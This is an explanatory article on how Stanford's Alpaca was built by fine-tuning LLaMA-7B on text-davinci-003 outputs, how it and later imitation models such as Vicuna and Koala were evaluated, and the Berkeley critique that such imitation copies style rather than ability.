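# Stanford Alpaca and the dispute over imitating proprietary language models

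## What was Alpaca, and how was it made for under $600?

Stanford Alpaca is a language model with seven billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) that answers instructions typed in ordinary English. Researchers at Stanford University announced it on 13 March 2023. They started from LLaMA-7B, the smallest of a family of models that Meta had released the month before, and trained it further on 52,000 instructions and answers, all written by OpenAI's commercial model text-davinci-003. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues reported in *Alpaca* that this cost less than $600 and that Alpaca and text-davinci-003 did about equally well in a small blind comparison. Other groups soon reused the method. In May 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that models made this way pick up the style of the system they copy but little of its ability.

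### From completing text to following instructions

LLaMA-7B is a base model, meaning Meta trained it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison (2023) calls such a model a sentence completion engine. Given "The first man on the moon was", it will probably supply a name. Given a request for a poem about pandas, it may write a poem, but it may also continue with a second request or a comment on the first. People therefore learned to prompt base models with the opening of the text they wanted instead of a request. For example, "Here is a poem about pandas:" works better than "Write me a poem about pandas!" Meta's FAQ for LLaMA gave the same advice.

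Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, measured how badly a base model can do without such care. They gave the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 119 language tasks, each with a written definition but no worked examples. It scored 6.8 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. It mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop.

The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning: further training on example prompts together with the answers the model should give. When the prompts are instructions, the procedure goes by the name of instruction tuning. For one example, the quantity that training tries to reduce (the loss) is

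$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the desired response, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next correct token after the prompt and the response so far. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Each update shifts the weights slightly to make the desired responses more probable.

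Alpaca's training code, which the Stanford group published on its tatsu-lab GitHub account, uses a special label to exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss, so the sum covers only the response. The code also adds an end-of-text marker to every answer, so the model is trained to stop. Excluding the prompt seems to have mattered little. Huerta-Enochian (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, repeated Alpaca's training with ten weights on the prompt tokens, from zero to full, and found no significant effect on thirteen benchmarks when using the original data.

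### Self-Instruct

Instruction tuning needs thousands of examples, and people are slow and expensive at writing them. Wang and colleagues had a language model write most of them. Their method, Self-Instruct, runs in a loop:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked instance. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two machine-written, and puts them into a prompt as a numbered list. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
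2. A separate request asks GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, that is, one with a small set of possible labels.
3. Another request has GPT-3 write an input, where the task needs one, and an output. For classification tasks it writes the label before the input. With the usual order the inputs leaned towards one label: for a task of detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences.
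4. A filter discards malformed examples and near-duplicates. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7.

ROUGE-L compares two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is $2L/(m+n)$. "Write a poem about pandas" (five words) and "Write a poem about the sea" (six words) share four words, so their score is 8/11, or 0.73, and the filter would reject whichever came second.

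The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances for about $600. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338 and raised its score on the 119 tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. Apart from the 175 seeds, GPT-3 had generated all the training data itself, so fine-tuning probably made it use what it already knew more readily and can hardly have given it new knowledge.

### What Alpaca changed

The Stanford group kept the seeds and the overlap filter but simplified most of the rest. The project's README, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, lists the main changes, and the details are in tatsu-lab's generation code.

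| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the data | GPT-3, a base model | text-davinci-003, already trained to follow instructions |
| Examples in each generation prompt | 8 instructions, 2 of them machine-written | 3 complete tasks, all human-written |
| Yield of one request | A few instructions, without answers | Up to 16 complete examples |
| Classification tasks | Separate procedure | No special treatment |
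| Instances per instruction | One or more | One |
| Cost of the data | About $600 | Under $500 |
| Model trained on the data | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | LLaMA-7B |

Alpaca's new prompt specifies a list of twenty varied tasks in English, each one or two sentences long and feasible for a text-only model, with answers under 100 words. Three seed tasks fill the first three places, and the code stops generation at number 20, so each request yields at most sixteen new instructions, although the README describes generating "20 instructions at once". The filters then drop instructions of three words or fewer, those over 150 words, those containing words such as "image" or "video", and those beginning "Write a program".

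Most of the saving came from batching. OpenAI charged for every token in both the prompt and the answer. Self-Instruct sent separate requests for every instruction, and each request began with a long set of worked examples. Alpaca used one prompt to generate as many as sixteen finished examples, which spread the cost of the prompt across them.

Alpaca's more consequential change to Self-Instruct was replacing the model that wrote the data. Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on its own output, whereas Alpaca trained a much smaller student, LLaMA-7B, on the output of a stronger teacher, text-davinci-003. Such training is generally called distillation, though in an older and narrower sense of the term the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible token. The Stanford group had no access to those probabilities or to the teacher's weights, only to the text that any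 paying customer could get. A student trained on the text of a proprietary teacher is called an imitation model.

Wang and colleagues had already tried something close to this. In a side experiment, they kept the instructions in their dataset but had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the new version did 10 percent better in human evaluation than the model trained on GPT-3's own answers. Alpaca's $500 partly bought the benefit of the human demonstrations and rankings that OpenAI had paid for when it trained its instruction-following models.

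### One example, and 1,220 updates

Each record in the dataset has an instruction, an output and, in about 40 percent of cases, an input. The training code puts these into a fixed template. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which describes a later, corrected version of the data, cites the record below as faulty.

| Part of the template | Content | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Fixed wording: an instruction and some context follow; write a response that completes the request | No |
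| Instruction | "Summarize the given article in 200 Words." | No |
| Input | A bare link to a BBC News page | No |
| Response | "The recent protests in Belarus are part of a growing wave of discontent…" | Yes |
| End | End-of-text marker | Yes |

The teacher could not open the link, so it made up the summary. Training on this record rewards the student for doing the same.

For the 7B model, the README lists a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ (which sets how far each update moves the weights), three epochs (passes through the data), and a maximum length of 512 tokens. The dataset has 52,002 examples, according to tatsu-lab's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, so at 128 examples per update, each pass takes about 406 updates and all three take about 1,220. The examples are short, averaging about 20 tokens of instruction and input and 65 of response by Huerta-Enochian's count,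 so the whole dataset comes to 4.4 million tokens without the template.

This was full fine-tuning. Levanter's *Custom Fine-Tuning*, a tutorial that reproduces Alpaca, defines the term as modifying all of a model's parameters. By the README's estimate, this takes 112 gigabytes of memory for a model of this size, which exceeds the capacity of a single 80-gigabyte A100 processor. The group used eight A100s for three hours.

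That makes 24 GPU-hours, so a bill under $100 implies a price of no more than about $4.20 per GPU-hour. At under $500 for 52,002 examples, each example cost less than one cent. Taori and colleagues said their first training run was not efficient, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, ran the same training on four A100s in 80 minutes, a little over five GPU-hours.

The $600 covers the API calls and the rented processors. It excludes what Meta spent on LLaMA, what OpenAI spent on text-davinci-003, and the researchers' own time. Taori and colleagues acknowledged their reliance on Meta. They named a strong pretrained model as one of two things researchers could not otherwise get on an academic budget, and credited Meta with providing one.

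### How good was the data?

Wang and colleagues had one author check a sample of 200 instructions from their dataset, with one instance each. The author judged 92 percent of the instructions to be valid tasks, 79 percent of the inputs appropriate and 58 percent of the outputs acceptable. All the fields were valid in 54 percent of the examples. These figures describe text generated by the base GPT-3, but writers sometimes apply them to Alpaca's data, which came from a better model with a different prompt.

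The closest equivalent for Alpaca is an audit at Huawei, reported in *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023). Seventeen professional language experts reviewed 6,000 pairs sampled from the Alpaca data. They set 1,088 aside and found that 2,301 of the rest, or 46.8 percent, needed revision. The experts checked for richness of detail and a warm tone as well as correctness and relevance, so a correct but curt answer could fail, and the 46.8 percent is not an error rate.

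Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to grade all 52,002 examples for accuracy. Only 9,229, or 18 percent, scored at least 4.5 out of 5. Lowering the cutoff to 4.0 raises the number to about 39,000, so the count depends heavily on where the cutoff is set. The scores were still somewhat informative. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on only the top 9,229 examples, and three human judges compared its answers to 160 prompts with those of a 13B model trained on the full set. The model trained on fewer examples won 63 times, tied 64 and lost 33. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the model trained on the full set scored slightly higher, 47.9 to 46.1.

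None of these audits gives a clear figure for how many of Alpaca's answers were wrong, but all found that faults were common. The Stanford group conceded in its datasheet that some of the instructions may have no good answer.

### The release

On the first day, the group published the data, the code that generated it and the training recipe, and opened a public demo. It had to wait for Meta's permission to release the weights. It later released them as a "diff", a file of differences from LLaMA's weights, which is useful only to someone who already has LLaMA.

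Taori and colleagues ruled out commercial use for three reasons. LLaMA's licence forbade it. OpenAI's terms of use, as quoted by Willison, forbade customers from using its services to develop "large scale models that compete with OpenAI". And the group had not built adequate safety measures; according to the Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card*, the model had no training on human feedback. The project's documents list different licences for the data. The README gives a non-commercial Creative Commons licence, the datasheet gives the Open Data Commons attribution licence, and the model card gives Apache 2.0.

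In the announcement, the group also weighed the risks of publishing. They wrote that revealing how easy the recipe was would help people who wanted to build harmful models, but that it might also prompt quick defensive work, and that academics needed an open model for controlled studies. They judged that the benefits were larger. They also argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and code added little further risk, because anyone could regenerate them cheaply.

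The demo worried the Stanford team more, because people could easily use it to produce spam and disinformation. The team filtered content with OpenAI's moderation service and added a statistical watermark to the output, so that others could detect, with some probability, that a text came from Alpaca. They acknowledged that anyone who ran the weights or trained a copy could avoid both measures.

The Stanford team also acknowledged that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. In their example, Alpaca gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, instead of Dodoma.

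The group eventually closed the demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, and said that it had mostly served its purpose. The recipe remained available. On 16 March, three days after the announcement, Willison (2023) linked to step-by-step instructions from Replicate, a company that had already trained its own Alpaca.

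## Did Alpaca and its successors match the models they copied?

Alpaca tied with text-davinci-003 in the Stanford group's small test and lost to it in later, larger tests. Some later models, trained on answers from ChatGPT or GPT-4, beat text-davinci-003 in evaluations by an automated judge, but they stayed far behind ChatGPT on tests with right and wrong answers.

### The 90 to 89 result

The Stanford group tested Alpaca on 252 instructions that Wang and colleagues had written to evaluate Self-Instruct. They resemble what a user might type, on subjects such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Five students from the group compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced which. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. They wrote that the result surprised them and acknowledged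 that the test might be too small and too narrow.

Alpaca's win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges preferred its answer, was therefore 90/179. If the comparisons were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is

$$0.503 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{179}} = 0.503 \pm 0.073$$

or roughly 43 to 58 percent. The result rules out a large gap on these prompts, but it fits a modest lead for either model. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 1,070 comparisons.

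Taori and colleagues also did not explain why they reported only 179 results for 252 instructions. If the judges called the other 73 pairs ties, and each tie counts as half a win, Alpaca's win rate is still 50.2 percent. If the judges never compared those pairs, the result depends on how the researchers picked the 179.

The prompts may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the models. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which introduced a rival open model, argued that the best chatbots answered the Self-Instruct prompts so well that people struggled to see a difference. *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later compared 80 prompts from each of five collections and found the Self-Instruct set the worst at telling models apart.

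The students who acted as judges had built one of the two models, and nobody outside the project took part. There was still a case for using them, because ordinary crowdworkers cannot judge a computer program or a translation into first-order logic. For that reason, Wang and colleagues had asked the people who wrote the instructions to grade the answers.

### AlpacaFarm

Two months later, the same five students ran a larger test, reported in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). They retrained Alpaca and compared it with text-davinci-003 on 805 prompts, the 252 from Self-Instruct and 553 from four other collections. The judges were 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, whom the students picked from a pool of 34 because their choices on a qualification test matched the students' own more than 70 percent of the time.

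The crowdworkers preferred Alpaca in 40.7 percent of cases, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the shortfall from 50 percent is very unlikely to be due to chance. They preferred plain LLaMA-7B in only 6.5 percent. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers closed about four-fifths of the gap between LLaMA-7B and parity, which is a lot for $600.

The students had screened these judges for agreement with the students' own judgments, so different tastes probably explain little of the drop from 50.3 percent. The wider range of prompts and luck in the first test may each explain some of it.

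Dubois and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on only 10,000 of the Alpaca examples. Its win rate was 44.3 percent, not reliably different from the 40.7 percent for the model trained on all 52,000. Wang and colleagues had found a similar plateau with GPT-3, whose human ratings barely improved beyond 16,000 instructions. A student model seems to get most of the benefit of this kind of data from a relatively small number of examples.

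### Why AlpacaEval gave a lower figure

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses nearly the same 805 prompts and has GPT-4 choose between the answers. Alpaca's win rate on it was 26.5 percent.

| Test | Judges | Prompts | Longest answer allowed | Alpaca's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Five student authors | 179 results from a set of 252 | Not reported | 50.3% |
| AlpacaFarm | 16 crowdworkers | 805 | 300 tokens | 40.7% |
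| AlpacaFarm | 13 automated judges | 805 | 300 tokens | 39.2% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 805 | 2,000 tokens | 26.5% |

The switch from human to automated judges probably explains little of the fall. AlpacaFarm's automated judges, 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts, gave the same model a score within two points of the crowdworkers' score.

Length looks like the bigger cause. Li and colleagues raised the limit on answers from 300 tokens to 2,000 and had text-davinci-003 regenerate its reference answers without a limit, which made them longer. Alpaca was trained on answers averaging about 65 tokens, so it probably made little use of the extra room. Li and colleagues also merged each instruction with its input, which affected a quarter of the prompts, whereas Alpaca's training template kept them separate. For these reasons, they warn against comparing scores across the two benchmarks.

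The AlpacaFarm figure is the best available evidence of which model people preferred when both wrote short answers. AlpacaEval is more useful for ranking many models cheaply against one fixed model. Neither measures how good the answers were, because two models that are wrong equally often can tie. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) points out that relative scores of this kind cannot show whether a model invents facts 1 percent of the time or 50 percent.

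### The wave of 2023

Other groups were using Alpaca's method to imitate newer models. LMSYS, a team from Berkeley and several other universities, released Vicuna on 30 March 2023. The team had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The training cost around $300. Koala, from Berkeley, was also trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. All seven of its authors co-wrote the Berkeley critique of imitation that May.

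Nomic AI trained GPT4All on several hundred thousand answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Baize was trained on conversations in which ChatGPT played both sides. GPT4-Alpaca kept Alpaca's instructions but used answers from GPT-4. By contrast, employees of the software company Databricks wrote 15,000 examples for Dolly, and volunteers wrote the conversations for Open Assistant.

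LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. They had GPT-4 write 80 questions and score each answer out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 in total, which is 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. In a footnote, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and they also noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

The percentage is also easy to misread, because even a model with no instruction tuning gets a high one. In a separate pairing, plain LLaMA-13B scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or 74 percent of Vicuna's quality by the same arithmetic. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45 percent of the questions.

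Even so, some people concluded that the leading companies were about to lose their advantage. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued this in a memo that circulated inside the company in early April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), Sernau thought Google was losing its edge to open models such as LLaMA, not to OpenAI. *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* quotes him as writing that open developers, with $100 and models of 13 billion parameters, were getting results that Google found hard to achieve with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, adding that they disagreed with it.

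Sernau's $100, like the $600 quoted for Alpaca, leaves out what Meta had spent on the base model. According to LMSYS, pretraining LLaMA-13B took 135,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $560,000 at the highest hourly price consistent with the Stanford group's bill.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had drawn a narrower conclusion from Alpaca in March. He argued that a company that sells access to its model, even through an API, lets competitors copy the expensive tuning that makes the model useful. A competitor would still need its own base model, and on this view the copy's ability would depend largely on that base model. His argument is therefore compatible with an imitation that behaves like the original but has much less knowledge.

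### What the benchmarks showed

Win rates could not establish whether imitation models had the abilities of the models they copied. In June 2023, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B separately on each of twelve datasets, then measured each resulting model's AlpacaEval win rate and its scores on standard benchmarks. These included MMLU, GSM (grade-school maths problems) and BBH (23 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning).

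| Training data for LLaMA-13B | Average answer in the data (tokens) | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | MMLU | GSM | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 21.9% | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 63.1% | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 |
| Baize | 53 | 21.9% | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 70.5% | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 |
| Dolly (human-written) | 91 | 13.7% | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 |
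| Open Assistant (human-written) | 213 | 58.1% | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 |
| Worked reasoning (human-written) | 53 | 6.0% | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | – | 83.6% | 67.9 | 76.0 | 66.1 |

Training LLaMA-13B on Alpaca's data raised its MMLU score by 2.7 points but lowered its GSM and TydiQA scores. The drop on GSM may be partly noise. All the GSM scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 questions, so the fall from 14.5 to 9.5 would be only ten answers. The score fell further on TydiQA, a test of answering questions in eleven languages, from 43.2 to 31.1. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspected that training on data with little step-by-step reasoning and few foreign languages had made the model lose some of its earlier abilities. LLaMA-13B trained on Alpaca's data still scored far below ChatGPT.

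Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca use the same instructions and differ only in the answers, so comparing them isolates the effect of the answers. With GPT-4's answers, the win rate against text-davinci-003 rose from 21.9 to 63.1 percent. MMLU and BBH rose by about two points each and GSM by seven, while TydiQA fell again, to 23.5. Judged by win rate alone, the 13-billion-parameter model would seem to have overtaken text-davinci-003.

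A model could also improve at arithmetic and still do poorly with the judge. Training on human-written examples of worked reasoning raised the GSM score from 14.5 to 40.0, but the resulting model won only 6 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

Model size also made little difference to the judge's ratings. Trained on Alpaca's data, the 7B model won 21.4 percent of comparisons and the 13B model won 21.9 percent, although the 13B base model had scored almost 11 points higher on MMLU.

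Training on the ShareGPT conversations, which were mostly with ChatGPT, raised scores by 7 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM. Unlike the Berkeley group, Wang, Ivison and colleagues concluded that imitation data can bring real improvement if it covers a wide enough range of skills. But even their 65-billion-parameter model, trained on a mixture of human-written and GPT-written data, averaged 56.7 across all the tests, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT.

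### Judges prefer longer answers

GPT-4's answers in GPT4-Alpaca were about two and a half times as long as those of text-davinci-003, and judges tend to favour longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62 percent of the time, and preferred an answer with a list to one without 69 percent of the time. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rates of their 13B models and the average number of unique tokens in the models' answers.

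Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more useful information. But Li and colleagues observed that both crowdworkers and automated judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy. In their tests, a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human judges 62.2 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for a single human judge and 69.2 percent for their GPT-4 judge.

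ChatGPT's results show how much answer length can affect a score. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and it beat text-davinci-003 in 52.9 percent of cases. A 7B model scored slightly higher, at 55.1 percent, and its further training on human preferences had more than doubled the length of its answers. On AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT had no such limit, it won 86.1 percent of comparisons and the 7B model won 41.2 percent.

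Later versions of AlpacaEval correct for answer length. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Although the correction doesn't address the judge's other biases, it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where internet users vote on answers, from about 0.93 to 0.98.

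Length bias probably had little to do with the original tie, because Alpaca had learned from text-davinci-003 to answer briefly. The bias matters much more for the models that followed, and for experiments on which training data is best. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, LLaMA's successor, on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained on all 52,000 examples in 72.4 percent of comparisons, and preferred the other in 15.2 percent. People told to ignore length also preferred the long-answer model, in 71.0 percent of 425 judgements.

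The model may just have learned to write more, since its answers averaged 225 tokens against 86. Zhao and colleagues checked this with another base model, Mistral-7B. They prompted the version trained on all 52,000 examples to write more, so that its answers were about as long as those of the version trained on the longest examples. The version trained on the longest examples still won more often than it lost, but its wins fell from 78.8 to 56.3 percent and its losses rose from 9.5 to 23.2 percent. Length seems to explain a good part of the preference, but the longer examples probably also taught something useful, such as how to organise a detailed answer.

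The training examples do not seem to have taught the models much knowledge. On MMLU, Llama-2 scored 46.6 before fine-tuning, 45.7 after training on 1,000 examples, and 47.0 after training on 52,000. The two fine-tuned models also performed similarly on AlpacaEval 2.0, which replaces text-davinci-003 with a much stronger opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. The model trained on 1,000 examples had a win rate of 3.2 percent, and the one trained on 52,000 had a win rate of 2.7 percent.

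### Can anyone rerun the original comparison?

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the comparison with new answers from both models, because text-davinci-003 has been retired and OpenAI never released its weights. OpenAI gave developers until 4 January 2024 to replace the model and recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it described as "trained similarly". Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 14 June 2024 as the retirement date for the Azure copy.

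A partial rerun is still possible. The AlpacaEval software comes with stored answers from text-davinci-003 to all 805 prompts, including the 252 from Self-Instruct, and anyone with LLaMA's weights can rebuild Alpaca. A larger group of new judges could therefore compare the two models on the original prompts and be told to check the facts. The conditions would differ slightly, because text-davinci-003 wrote the stored answers after the first test and without a length limit. Harder prompts might separate the two models better, but text-davinci-003 is no longer available to answer them.

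## What did "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" test and find?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output and compared them with ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the training did not improve scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and some scores fell. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from copying proprietary ones.

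The authors, all at Berkeley, were partly criticising their own work. In April, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Koala* that their chatbot matched or beat ChatGPT in over half of cases. The critique appears to have tested Koala models, since its link to the trained weights leads to Koala's page.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT. It did not test Alpaca, which was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, or use any of Alpaca's data. Its criticism applies to Alpaca because the method is the same, and the benchmark scores that Wang, Ivison and colleagues got with Alpaca's data also support it.

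### Broad and local imitation

Gudibande and colleagues distinguished between copying a teacher model across all its behaviour (broad imitation) and copying it on one task (local imitation).

For broad imitation, the researchers gathered ChatGPT conversations that people had already put online. About 50,000 came from ShareGPT, after they removed duplicates and non-English text. Another 27,000 answers came from HC3, a public collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and 10,000 exchanges came from ChatGPT bots on Discord. The requests varied widely. On average, a request had a word-overlap score of 8 percent with its closest match in the dataset, compared with 61 percent in an established instruction dataset of similar size.

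For local imitation of factual question answering, the group prompted ChatGPT with sets of five question-and-answer pairs, drawn from ten seeds, and had it generate 6,000 more. The final version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added a second task, summarisation, with 200,000 ChatGPT summaries as training data.

The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. The imitation data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, so Alpaca's 4.4 million would be near the low end. Training made one pass over the data, with the loss computed only on ChatGPT's side of the conversation.

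The group hired 71 Mechanical Turk workers to judge answers to 255 prompts. For each prompt, three workers compared an imitation model's answer with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and the majority decided. The group left out coding and non-English prompts because crowdworkers could not reliably judge the answers. It also had GPT-4 judge the same pairs.

They also ran four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), HumanEval (programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions about subjects on Wikipedia). GSM8K was another addition to the final version.

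### High ratings, flat benchmarks

The imitation models followed instructions that the base models often ignored, and the researchers said they were surprised by how good the imitations looked. But the ratings soon levelled off as the researchers added data. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

The 70 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts ties in the imitation model's favour. Two equally good models that tied 40 percent of the time would each score 70 percent. The same score would put the imitation model ahead if ties were rarer than that, and behind if they were more common. The group did not report how many ties there were.

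Broad imitation left LLaMA-13B's scores flat or lower on all four benchmarks, regardless of the amount of data. Scores rose steadily when the base model changed from GPT-2 to LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-13B, and so did the ratings from crowdworkers and GPT-4.

### How much of the gap did imitation close?

For two tasks, the group published exact scores for the base models, the imitation models and ChatGPT. These make it possible to work out how much of the distance to the teacher each kind of training covered:

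$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{imitation model} - \text{base model}}{\text{ChatGPT} - \text{base model}}$$

The Natural Questions scores are percentages of exactly correct answers. The summarisation scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Task and model | Base model | Broad data | Targeted data | ChatGPT | Gap closed by broad data | Gap closed by targeted data |
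|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −50% | 36% |
| Natural Questions, 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −45% | 64% |
| Summarisation, 7B | 22.18 | 28.69 | 29.21 | 39.89 | 37% | 40% |
| Summarisation, 13B | 27.25 | 30.66 | 33.64 | 39.89 | 27% | 51% |

The Natural Questions results match the paper's description. Training on targeted data closed most of the gap between the 13B model and ChatGPT, while training on broad data lowered both models' scores.

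On summarisation, by contrast, broad data closed 37 percent of the gap for the 7B model, nearly as much as the targeted summaries did. Gudibande and colleagues called this a slight improvement and wrote in their abstract that imitation models close "little to none" of the gap on tasks with little support in the imitation data. The 37 percent figure is hard to reconcile with that description. Summarisation requests made up only 4 percent of a small sample of ShareGPT queries they sorted by hand, while coding and general questions made up 16 percent each and brought no gains on the benchmarks.

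The amount of similar training data therefore doesn't explain which tasks improved. A more likely explanation is that LLaMA-7B could already summarise an article but often failed to do so when asked, and broad imitation fixed that. The same fix wouldn't be enough for factual questions, because the model also has to know the answer.

The table also complicates the advice to improve base models first, because in two cases adding data helped more than nearly doubling the model's size. On Natural Questions, the 7B model trained on 6,000 targeted examples scored 22, while the plain 13B model scored 20. On summarisation, even the 7B model trained on broad data from free conversations beat the plain 13B model.

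### What the models copied

To explain why the models did so much better with crowdworkers than on the benchmarks, the group compared the style of each model's answers with that of ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to each prompt, which gave a rough ceiling. The last column below uses the same gap calculation, with that ceiling in place of the teacher's score.

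| Measure | Plain LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Gap closed at 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
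| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens. By then the models had almost completely adopted ChatGPT's confident tone, but they were slower to pick up its habit of using lists.

The group illustrates style without substance with a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT answered with an overview, a list and a summary. It explained, mostly correctly, that a second network (the critic) estimates how good a situation is, which makes learning more stable. The imitation model's answer had the same layout and assured tone, but it described standard REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. The group judged the whole answer inaccurate.

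This is one example picked for the paper, which does not report a fact-check of the 255 answers that the crowdworkers rated. Its evidence that the models' facts were weak comes mainly from Natural Questions. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the crowdworkers were overlooking factual errors, but the paper did not measure whether they were.

Some of the style that the models copied was useful. Training on more imitation data made them produce less toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to provoke offensive continuations. ChatGPT often declines to continue such text, and the imitation models learned to do the same. They gained some of the benefit of OpenAI's safety training without the researchers having to repeat it.

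### The argument for better base models

Gudibande and colleagues drew a general conclusion from these results. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A language model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, and ChatGPT had absorbed far more from the web than LLaMA had.
2. A modest amount of fine-tuning mainly trains a model to bring out what it already knows.
3. An imitation dataset is too small to supply what is missing. The group gave a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between pretraining data and imitation data. Meta pretrained LLaMA-13B on about a trillion tokens, so even 150 million tokens is more than 6,000 times less.
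4. More imitation data of this kind will therefore not close the gap, and a better base model will do more.

The paper's argument depends mostly on its claim about fine-tuning. Other researchers were making the same claim at the time, calling it the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and later training teaches the format in which to use it. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) independently supported a version of this in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They found that instruction tuning added no knowledge or skill, and that a model's knowledge got worse when they updated all of its weights, as the Stanford group did with Alpaca.

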